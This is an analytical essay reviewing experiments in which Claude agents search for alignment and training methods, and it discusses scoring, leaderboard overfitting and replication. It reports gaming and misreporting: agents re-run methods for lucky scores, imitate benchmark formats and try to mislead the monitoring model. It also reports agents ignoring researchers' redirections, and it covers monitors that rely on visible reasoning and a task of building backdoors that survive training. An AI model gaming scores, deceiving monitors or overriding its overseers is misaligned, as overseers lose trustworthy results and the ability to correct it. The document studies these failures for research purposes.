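In *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) writes that people's only meaningful role in the experiment was to propose research directions. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects a major change once AI systems can do this well themselves. But people had also already chosen the problem, score, models and datasets, and those choices strongly affected whether the search could work. If the models had taken a week to train, for instance, the agents could have tried very few ideas.

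People also had to change the plan when the agents gamed the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the ways the agents did this, and new ones appeared after they patched the environment. They disqualified the entries they caught, moved the search to the dataset that was hardest to game, and decided to test the winners on different kinds of data. A fully automatic search would have kept whatever scored highest, including methods that ignored the teacher.

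The starting directions were short and deliberately vague. One agent's direction was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model knows without using labels). Another's was to consider weighting some training examples more than others. Writing nine such prompts takes little time, but someone has to know the field well enough to think of nine different approaches.

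### Why agents without directions converged

Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without separate starting directions. These agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score, though still almost triple the human baseline, which puts it just below 0.69. Their improvement over the researchers was about three fifths of the directed team's.

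Wen and colleagues measured the narrowing by having Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and then calculating the Shannon entropy of the mix at each point. Entropy is highest when the agents are spread evenly across many families. Nine agents in nine different families would have an entropy of 3.2 bits, while seven in one family and two in another would have less than 0.8. The entropy stayed high when the agents had separate directions and fell quickly when they didn't.

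A large search gains less when its ideas are similar, because their results tend to rise and fall together. In the previous section's normal model, if every pair of attempts has a correlation of r, the expected gap between the top score and the average is multiplied by √(1 − r). The best of 100 independent attempts would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.75, the best would be about 1.25 above, roughly what six independent attempts would achieve.

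The experiment doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement. The directions came from people who knew the field, so some directions may have led agents to better ideas than the agents would have found alone. Each condition also had only one team, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. A comparison with nine randomly chosen directions would help separate the value of diversity from that of the researchers' judgement.

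### Whether the search was brute force

Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. This is closer to a chemical library than their main experiment, and it worked much worse than that experiment did. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and more rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many others sounded sensible but didn't work, and the agents used computing time on them when they could have redirected it after the first bad results.

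A fixed workflow also hurt performance. It required agents to propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick check and then train in full. An agent whose idea depended on an untested assumption still had to go through the whole sequence. When agents could choose their own steps, they often tested the assumption with a small experiment and went ahead only if it held. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these development runs at full scale, but the findings were consistent across many runs.

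The agents in the main experiment therefore did more than test a large number of candidates. If a method fails, an agent can read the training log to find out why. Wen and colleagues describe a run in which the gradients, the signals that tell a model how to adjust, become so large that training breaks down. A search based only on final scores might abandon the whole approach, but an agent can see what happened, change a setting and try again. In drug discovery, this would be closer to the work chemists do after a screen than to the screen itself.

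*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared blind and adaptive search directly. In its system, a language model proposes ideas in plain words, a model writes the code for them, and a cluster of processors runs the experiments. One task was to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. During the search, however, each experiment trained the model for a fixed 25 minutes and was scored on the model's performance at the end.

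In the blind version, GPT-5 proposed up to 240 ideas without seeing any results. In the adaptive version, it proposed the same number in three batches of 80, using a form of evolutionary search. Part of each later batch combined or varied earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to be new. The two versions did about equally well on the first batch, but the adaptive one was clearly ahead from the second batch onwards. The comparison covers only one model and one task, but it supports the view that learning from results accounts for much of the improvement that people attribute to volume.

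Longer adaptive searches had mixed success against people:

| Task | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to solve mathematics problems (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training a small language model (time needed) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from the best student in a Stanford graduate course. The search beat it by only 0.6 points after trying 500 ideas, so its lead could easily come from picking the best of many noisy scores, although the student's score was also picked as the best of a group. The search's winning method appeared early and combined a simplified training objective with careful tuning. On the other task, the best human entry on a public leaderboard was more than nine times as fast as what the search found after trying 800 ideas. More rounds might not have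 closed that gap, because only one of the three models that Si and colleagues tested kept improving clearly as the search went on.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it becomes more likely to propose ideas that score well. In the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34%, with ideas that failed to run counted as zero. But the best idea's score did not improve from round to round. The model had learned to propose simple ideas that were likely to run. On the language-model task, two common ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 near the end.

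A search needs only one excellent idea, so raising the average helps little if it means giving up the unusual attempts. Si and colleagues showed how to search for a high score more efficiently, but they did not test whether any of the winning ideas worked on other datasets or larger models.

### When a simple search is enough

The simplest form of adaptive search is greedy search, in which an agent changes its current best method and keeps the change only if the score improves. Tree search keeps several branches open, so an agent can return to an earlier version and develop it in a different direction. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, including privacy, fairness and making models forget specific data.

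Each agent made three attempts at every task, with 100 experiments per attempt. All of them used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so their results differed mainly because of how they searched. The agents saw only validation scores, and the system tested each winner once on hidden data. This avoids the main weakness of the scoring in Anthropic's experiment. Zou and colleagues measured improvement as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible scores.

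The AI Scientist v2, a tree-search agent, had the highest average improvement at 0.193, just ahead of the greedy agent Autoresearch at 0.192. The first version of The AI Scientist, which writes its ideas in advance and doesn't use the results of one to improve another, averaged only 0.132. That fits with the poor results of Anthropic's pre-generated ideas. But AIRA, a more sophisticated tree-search agent, also averaged 0.132, so using feedback does not guarantee a better result.

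Zou and colleagues think the best strategy depends on how common improvements are. A greedy agent can collect small improvements one after another when there are many, but it gets stuck when nearly all changes fail, because it rejects any step that doesn't bring an immediate gain. When they divided the tasks this way, the greedy agent came first where improvements were common and sixth where they were rare. They then built an agent that starts with greedy search and explores several branches once progress stops, and it averaged 0.208. Its lead is small compared with the differences between tasks, and they divided the tasks only after seeing the results, so the evidence is suggestive.

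The number of different kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its final result (0.01). Agents tended to do slightly better if they moved far from the starting code in a consistent direction. Chen and colleagues likewise found no correlation between breadth of ideas and performance. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding about starting directions, because a team may benefit from starting its members on different approaches even if each member does best by concentrating on one.

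Spending more on language-model use didn't predict better results in *FML-bench* either. But every agent had the same number of experiments, so this is evidence about whether more deliberation per experiment helps, and only weak evidence about whether more experiments would.

Improvements seem to be common on Anthropic's chat task. A small change to a known method reached 0.68, and even the agents that kept repeating one another nearly tripled the human baseline. On an alignment problem where almost every change fails, 800 hours of similar search would probably achieve much less, and a researcher who knew where to start would be more valuable.

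## A test of researchers' ideas against machine search

The April experiment covered one problem, and its two researchers only tuned known methods. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues ran a broader test. They set agents to work on ten alignment failures and collected ideas for seven of them from 28 researchers. They then tested those ideas against the agents' methods and also used them as starting points for new searches.

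### Ten failures, five agents on each

The ten failures are sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, power seeking, privacy violations, social bias, concealing uncertainty, prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in a document or tool output), hallucination (making claims that a given source doesn't support) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, that had a lot of room to improve.

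A search began with four agents surveying published methods. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the survey and a shared leaderboard, choose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any of the method's results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the answers of a larger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the trained model. The agents knew which benchmarks counted toward the score but never saw the test questions.

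Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was a closed fraction, the share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 has a closed fraction of 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product, and it counts as zero if any benchmark fails to improve:

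| Method | Closed fractions | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate gain everywhere | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Large gain on two, slight gain on the third | 0.9, 0.9, 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Large gain on two, none on the third | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The geometric mean ranks the moderate method first, whereas an ordinary average would rank it last. Using the geometric mean also had a large effect on real scores. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another but scored only 26% overall, which implies that it closed about 8% on the third benchmark.

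Two tests were separate from this score. A hidden benchmark measured the same failure with different material, and a capability check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

### Researchers' ideas as competitors

The 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and submitted it as a written plan covering the training objective and the data. They could use AI assistants to search the literature and help with writing, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues implemented the 30 ideas, trained the target model three times with each, and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

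| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Agents' best method | Hours until the agents were ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51% (68%) | 82% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2% (15%) | 79% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 0% (23%) | 41% | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |

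The figures in brackets are for ideas that would have scored higher but failed the capability check. The agents beat the human ideas on all seven failures. They took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours). On the three failures without human ideas, the agents closed 39% (concealing uncertainty), 40% (hallucination) and 57% (privacy) of the gap.

The main caveat is that the researchers never saw a result. Training methods usually need adjustment, and under this scoring a plan with one badly chosen setting can score zero. An agent that scored zero could change the setting and try again. On social bias, the agents themselves took 6.7 hours to find anything that scored above zero, so the zeros for four untested human plans are weak evidence about the researchers' judgement. The human idea that closed 68% of the deception gap might have passed the capability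 check with a gentler version of the same training.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck could have inflated it. The benchmarks have about 200 questions on average. As a rough estimate, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, or 7 points of closed fraction if the baseline is also 50%. Averaging three benchmarks reduces this to about 4 points, and the luckiest of 150 equally good methods would then look about 11 points better than it was. The agents' leads on deception (31 points) and jailbreaks (57 points) are much larger than that, but their 14-point lead on sycophancy is only slightly larger. The sycophancy score is also probably noisier than most, because scores on one of its benchmarks barely changed.

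Anthropic's announcement compares 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for the researchers. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several searches, whereas the 20% is the average of six single attempts. Comparing the best result from each side is fairer, and gives 82% for the agents against 51% for the researchers. The announcement also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That figure matches a comparison with the human idea that scored 68%, so it seems to leave out the capability check.

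Finally, the participants may not be the field's strongest researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people at frontier laboratories may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

Even with these caveats, the experiment gives a rough estimate of how many tested attempts can substitute for human judgement. Most teams of agents tried at least 150 methods in at most 48 hours. At an even pace, they would have tried about 20 in 6.4 hours, or more if the search ended before 48 hours. The agents therefore needed roughly 20 or more tested attempts to beat the best of a handful of untested human plans. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost about $130 over that time, not counting graphics processors, while a single human plan could cost $1,200. On problems like these, where an attempt takes half an hour, testing many methods is much cheaper than paying researchers for plans.

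### Researchers' ideas as starting points

A better test of whether agents need human taste is to give them human ideas and see if they improve. Chen and colleagues ran 30 new searches that each started from one of the human ideas, and 30 on the same failures that started from only the literature survey. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then build on it, but they could abandon it if they had given it a fair try and another approach was clearly better. The two groups ended up with similar scores.

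One likely reason is that the agents would have found much the same ideas anyway. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both start with facts that the model states correctly when asked neutrally, add some pressure to lie, and train the model to give its original answer. The human version concentrates on prompts where the model lied under pressure. The agents' version uses pairs of examples that differ only in whether they contain a true or a false statement, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything.

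The human ideas were somewhat more original than the agents' typical ones. AI judges scored them 45 out of 100 for distance from earlier work, compared with 37 for a matched sample of the agents' ideas, and 42 for how surprising they were, compared with 33. That extra originality evidently didn't help much once the agents had many attempts.

Both groups of agents had read published human research, so the experiment couldn't show whether agents can do without human ideas. It shows only that one more idea from an experienced person added little to a survey of published ones. The teams also had well over a hundred attempts, and a good starting point matters most when attempts are scarce.

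### How well the winning methods held up

On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For further tests, the researchers chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. They used it to retrain models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the improvement carried over.

Some hidden benchmarks were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, the agents had optimised on text tasks, but the hidden test required the model to use software tools. For power seeking, the hidden test was a set of unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised for.

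The most independent test was an audit with Petri, because nobody had used its ratings to choose the methods. In this open-source tool, one AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst moment of each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods were safer than untrained models on almost every kind of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The same was true of the larger models.

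The audit was less kind to the idea that more searching brings more safety. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard, counting only those that had passed the capability check and scored above zero:

| Audit rating (lower is safer) | Untrained model | Bottom method | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
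| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the leaderboard was about as safe as the winner on deception and nearly as safe on prompt injection. The bottom method for deception made the model worse than no training, although its benchmark score was positive. Finding a decent method therefore mattered a lot, but finding the highest scorer added little that the audit could detect. With four methods for each of two failures, the researchers couldn't tell whether the benefit levels off or just grows too slowly to measure. If it does level off, most later attempts in a search improve the score more than they improve the model.

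### The cost to instruction-following

The capability check can't support the claim in Anthropic's announcement that the agents found fixes for all ten failures without degrading capabilities. The check used 300 knowledge questions, 200 arithmetic problems and 200 instruction-following prompts, and disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before a method was disqualified.

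Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was small enough to be noise by itself, but if the training had no real effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten drops out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000. Some failures shared a target model, so the actual chance is higher. Arithmetic scores also fell, by 10 points for the reward-hacking method and 5 for the social-bias method, while general knowledge mostly held steady.

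A small loss may be acceptable in exchange for a safer model. But several winning methods lost almost as much as the check allowed. A search that rewards only safety does not penalise losses within the check's limit, so a more generous limit allows larger losses. Testing the finalists on a few thousand questions would have taken few resources and measured the loss properly.

### Why one benchmark was not enough

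Chen and colleagues also ran searches with a single benchmark as the score. One team of agents optimised for a prompt-injection benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. The team's winning method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third. The method worked against the first benchmark's style of attack but not against prompt injection in general.

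A larger version of the experiment used jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods, or about 150 per team. The main jailbreak search had proposed about the same number. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods' average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero. The main search had scored methods on three kinds of attack at once, and its top method improved on the hidden benchmark. Because the number of attempts was similar, the difference probably comes from the quality of the test.

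Requiring a gain on several benchmarks is like a drug company requiring a promising compound to work in a second assay. It helps to the extent that the benchmarks can go wrong in different ways. The researchers therefore required each benchmark for a given failure to differ from the others in its subject matter, the way its data were made, its scoring or the form of the conversation. They also read examples to check that the benchmark provoked the intended behaviour and that the model hadn't simply misunderstood the task. Choosing and checking the benchmarks took human judgement, and the single-benchmark runs suggest that the rest of the search depended on it.

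Several benchmarks can still share a flaw. A model that refuses nearly everything looks safe on any collection of harmful requests, so adding more of them won't reveal the problem. The jailbreak teams had a separate check that measured how often the model answered harmless questions. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this check had closed 80% of the gap on average, compared with 29% for those that passed. The check was easy to run and targeted one known source of false hits, as adding detergent does in an enzyme assay.

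The check mattered even more in two week-long searches on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Without it, both searches would have chosen a less helpful model. Twelve agents worked on each model and tried to reduce ten kinds of failure at once, with Petri's ratings as the score. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48, but the best one to pass all the checks reached only 22. Every submission with a score in between had made the model refuse more harmless requests. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winner scored 39, and all 12 rejected submissions with higher scores had also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

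More time would probably not have changed the outcome. The winning submission on the 72-billion-parameter model came in 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 beat it. The winner passed the refusal check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale, which may have been luck.

### Did the agents need different ideas?

In the April study, agents with separate starting directions did better than agents without them. The August study found no such benefit. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams of five agents that were given no human idea, one shared human idea, or a different human idea for each agent. They ran each kind of team seven times, whereas the April comparison had one team per condition. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error.

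Starting with different ideas increased the variety of the agents' methods only briefly. Entropy, the measure of variety that the April study also used, began at 1.9 bits with five different ideas and 1.5 bits with a shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and entropy later fell to about 0.4 bits in all the teams, which means that nearly all the agents were working on one kind of method. In April, separate directions had kept variety high throughout. The August result suggests that different starting points aren't enough to sustain variety, but it doesn't show whether sustained variety would have helped.

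The variety of methods fell only slightly on average across the ten main searches. Most searches settled on one kind of method part-way through, but those on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end. On sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer good answers over bad ones. Published work had already favoured both approaches. Converging on them does little harm if they are good, but there may have been no equally reliable established approach to April's weak-to-strong problem.

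Scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a search. Chen and colleagues call this quarter the exploratory phase, but the early gain is weak evidence that exploration was responsible. Random draws from a bell curve would produce much the same pattern, since the best of 37 draws is on average about 80% as far above the mean as the best of 150.

Forcing agents to be original had mixed results. In two extra searches, an AI judge rejected any method it didn't find surprising enough. For sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but the audit rated the new method less safe than the ordinary one. For power seeking, the score stayed at 41%, and the audit rated the new method much safer. In both cases, the benchmark score was a poor guide to which of two good methods would do better in the audit.

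### What the agents had to work with

The range of methods that agents were allowed to use mattered more than the number they tried, at least on sycophancy. Chen and colleagues repeated that search with different restrictions:

| Methods allowed | Best score |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers, public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitating example answers, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
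| Anything within the usual rules | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, the model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher copy of itself gives to every possible next word. The unrestricted winner also improved the teacher by shifting its internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy while it answered. It then trained the model to reproduce the result without the shift.

The second search in the table proposed the most methods but still came last. Similarly, screening more compounds from the company libraries couldn't help, because those libraries contained hardly any antibiotics. The search needed to include better kinds of method, and the agents added these themselves once the rules let them.

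The agents may also have benefited from one another's results and from the literature. Without the shared forum and leaderboard, the sycophancy score after 150 methods was 17% instead of 23%. Without internet access, it was 29% with a literature survey prepared in advance and 21% without one. But each figure comes from one search, and repeated searches under the same conditions differed by more than these gaps. That variation probably explains why agents working offline with the survey did better than agents with full access.

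### Flagged cheating

After the searches, an AI monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model that approved methods. Some cases fell into more than one category. One flagged method, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

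The true rate could be higher, because a monitor counts only the cheating it detects. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, since Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but it doesn't assume that future models' reasoning will.

The monitor, the agents, and the models that ran and judged the audits were all versions of Claude. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' mistakes more correlated than those of different people. They also expect the mistakes that survive optimisation to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. An audit by another company's model would have been useful.

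### A trial on a frontier model

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had been through some initial training with alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data for it but couldn't change the training method. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more aware of being tested.

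In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The April trial on Claude Sonnet 4 had brought no significant improvement. The new result suggests that agents' search can work on production-grade models.

But the search used the same audit as its target and its measure of success, whereas in the small-model experiments the audit had been a separate test. The 65% is therefore the best of over 50 attempts on a score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, and some of it may not carry over to other tests.

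Anthropic describes the winning data as about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison favours the winning data, because production training has to deal with far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do afterwards.

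The trial is also only a modest example of a weaker model aligning a stronger one. Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many benchmarks.

### Revisions and related work

No independent group appears to have published a replication yet, although the code is public. The closest related evidence is older and also comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak with little human help. The agent did better than baselines that didn't adapt to earlier results, which fits the view that agents gain from learning as they search.

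Chen and colleagues made more careful claims in a later version of the August paper. They dropped "reliably" from the title, wrote that the methods "largely" preserve capability, and described the human ideas as "one-shot". They also changed their explanation of why this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate. They had originally argued that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, "not a fallible human". In the revision, they refer to benchmarks specified in advance, as opposed to open-ended human judgement. The new wording is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks, and the agents' single-benchmark winners show how much the results depended on that choice.

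## How a run turns into noise

Most of the cheating flagged in the August study was re-running for luck, in which an agent resubmits the same method until random variation gives it a higher score. It was rare in that study and did little harm, but it can come to dominate a whole run.

A search usually begins as research because there are large gains to find. If a good idea raises the score by ten points, it hardly matters that identical runs differ by two. Later the gains shrink to about the size of this random variation, and the ranking at the top of the leaderboard then depends largely on luck. An agent discovers this when it resubmits a method and gets a different score. The leaderboard keeps only the best score, so another attempt can't lower the agent's rank, and the agent tries again. Other agents see its score rise and do the same to keep up.

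Agents sometimes describe this openly in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues quote one that called its situation "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that repeating the run was rational.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an organisation that studies automated alignment research, described three runs in detail. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents worked for roughly 16 hours and made about 200 submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. A held-out evaluation scored every submission, and the scores went on a leaderboard. The agents could read each other's work.

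The team also ran "check-ins", in which researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without the competition. Another model then rated, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

In the concept-learning run, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of features, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing feature from the others. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well. The check-ins showed problems that the researcher had missed, though they did not spoil the run as a whole. One agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly for the held-out score. A third had decided that differences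 in the held-out score were mostly noise, and had made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. It said at a check-in that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

In the backdoor run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the top of the leaderboard's scale almost immediately. They then designed harder tests for themselves, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make the behaviour last. The team considers this by far its most successful run. A repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way.

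The essay run went worst. The agents had to collect evidence that Claude's opinions on AI safety were spreading to the researchers who use it, and write a blog post arguing that this was happening. AI judges scored the drafts. On one part of the score, identical text got 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, a gap nearly two thirds as wide as the range across all drafts. All the agents ended up resubmitting the same text, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

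The researchers tried to rescue the run by asking the agents to try something new, changing the weights in the score, and supplying a draft that a person had been writing separately. Each time, the agents made a small adjustment or ran a brief test, saw no benefit and went back to resubmitting. The researchers' requests conflicted with the original instruction to maximise the score, and the agents followed that instruction instead. A second run used a different Claude model and lasted 16 hours instead of six, with the same result.

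Arcadia Impact thinks the backdoor run succeeded because the agents had no score to chase and so could pursue the purpose of the task. That is plausible, but the three tasks differed in other ways too. Agents can test whether a backdoor survives training, whereas the quality of an essay is a matter of opinion. The essay task also fixed the conclusion in advance, which the team suspects may have led the agents to think misrepresentation was acceptable.

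### The arithmetic of re-running

Suppose a method scores 50 on average, and identical runs vary around that with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best score rises with the number of runs although the method never changes:

| Runs of the same method | Expected best score | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 52.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 53.7 | 0 |
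| 200 | 55.5 | 0 |

Twenty runs therefore produce an apparent gain of about 3.7 points. This inflation can also hide real progress. If another agent finds a method that is truly 2 points better and runs it once, that run has only about a 22% chance of beating the best of the 20 re-runs. Other agents reading the leaderboard would probably build on the wrong method.

Re-running a method is tempting because the odds of setting a new record are good at first. The second run has a one in two chance of beating the first, and the twentieth has a one in 20 chance of beating all the earlier runs. If only one new idea in 50 would beat the current record, re-running offers better odds than trying a new idea until the agent has run its method about 50 times. Re-running also takes less work than thinking of something new.

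If a researcher runs the winning method once more and counts only the new score, the expected score is 50, because nobody selected that run for its high score. The new run has about a 3% chance of reaching 53.7, whereas a method that really averaged 53.7 would reach it about half the time.

A single replication is unbiased but noisy, so a result of 52 would leave the researcher unsure. The average of four fresh runs has a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2, which would usually settle the matter.

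A replication has to repeat every step where luck could have affected the result. Rescoring the same trained model removes luck in the judging but not in the training. Retraining the model and scoring it again removes both, but if the test questions stay the same, a method that happens to suit them will do well again.

### Consulting the same test data repeatedly

Luck in the test questions becomes a larger problem when agents use their scores to decide what to try next. If someone fixes 100 models in advance and tests each once, they can easily calculate how much luck could inflate the best score. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) argues that there is little cause for concern in that case, because machine-learning test sets typically contain at least 10,000 examples. But an agent designs its second model after seeing how the first one scored. Hardt explains in *The reusable holdout* (2015)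 that once a team changes a model in response to a test score, the model depends on the test data, and the usual guarantee that the score is accurate no longer holds.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the effect with artificial data. They generated 10,000 variables and a set of labels at random, so no model could truly do better than 50%. An imaginary analyst picked variables that seemed to predict the labels in the training data, and kept only those that also seemed predictive in a separate test set of 10,000 examples. With 500 variables, the resulting model appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. The analyst had used the test set only to confirm choices, but keeping the variables that passed selected for chance patterns in that set.

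Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test set. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and the program compares it with the test data. If the two roughly agree, the program returns only the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test result with random noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops answering. In the experiment with random data, this gave a valid estimate of the model's accuracy. According to Hardt, the number of times a test set can safely be used this way grows roughly with the square of its size, so twice as much data allows about four times as many uses.

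*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for leaderboards. The system publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the participant learns nothing from small fluctuations. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes it ten times as large. With the Ladder, the same increase in submissions makes the worst-case error at most about 1.3 times as large.

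These guarantees need a lot of test data. Ignoring constant factors, the Ladder's error limit is the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. With 150 submissions and 200 questions, the limit is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too loose to be useful. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so nine agents with separate accounts would need about nine times as much as one agent. Blum and Hardt suggest a version of the Ladder that applies the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of each participant, which removes the assumption that nobody holds several accounts.

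The Ladder also doesn't stop re-running for luck unless the margin is large. In the example above, suppose the published score is the method's true average of 50. With a margin of 2 points, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 20 re-runs gets through. A margin of 6 points cuts this to about 3%, but would also hide most real gains of less than 6 points. Averaging several runs before publishing a score reduces the noise, so the margin can be smaller.

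### Why public benchmarks held up

Machine-learning researchers have reused a few public test sets for years, so these dangers should have shown up there. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of the most popular image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran a wide range of existing models on them.

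Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If later models had only adapted to the old images, their gains should have shrunk on new ones. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. Small changes in how they selected ImageNet images moved accuracy by about 14 points, even though all the images were correctly labelled. They can't rule out that reusing the old tests contributed a similar amount to every model's drop, which would not affect the ranking.

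Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants see their scores on a public part of the test data during the competition, and a hidden part decides the winner. Even among the best submissions, the two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point. One speech-recognition competition had over 24,000 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples, but its public scores did not overstate performance. The competitions with larger gaps mostly had very small test sets or hidden data that differed from the public data. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

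Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons for these results. Researchers may behave like the Ladder, taking a new model seriously only if it clearly beats the last one. The models may also be so similar that few could exploit quirks of a test set.

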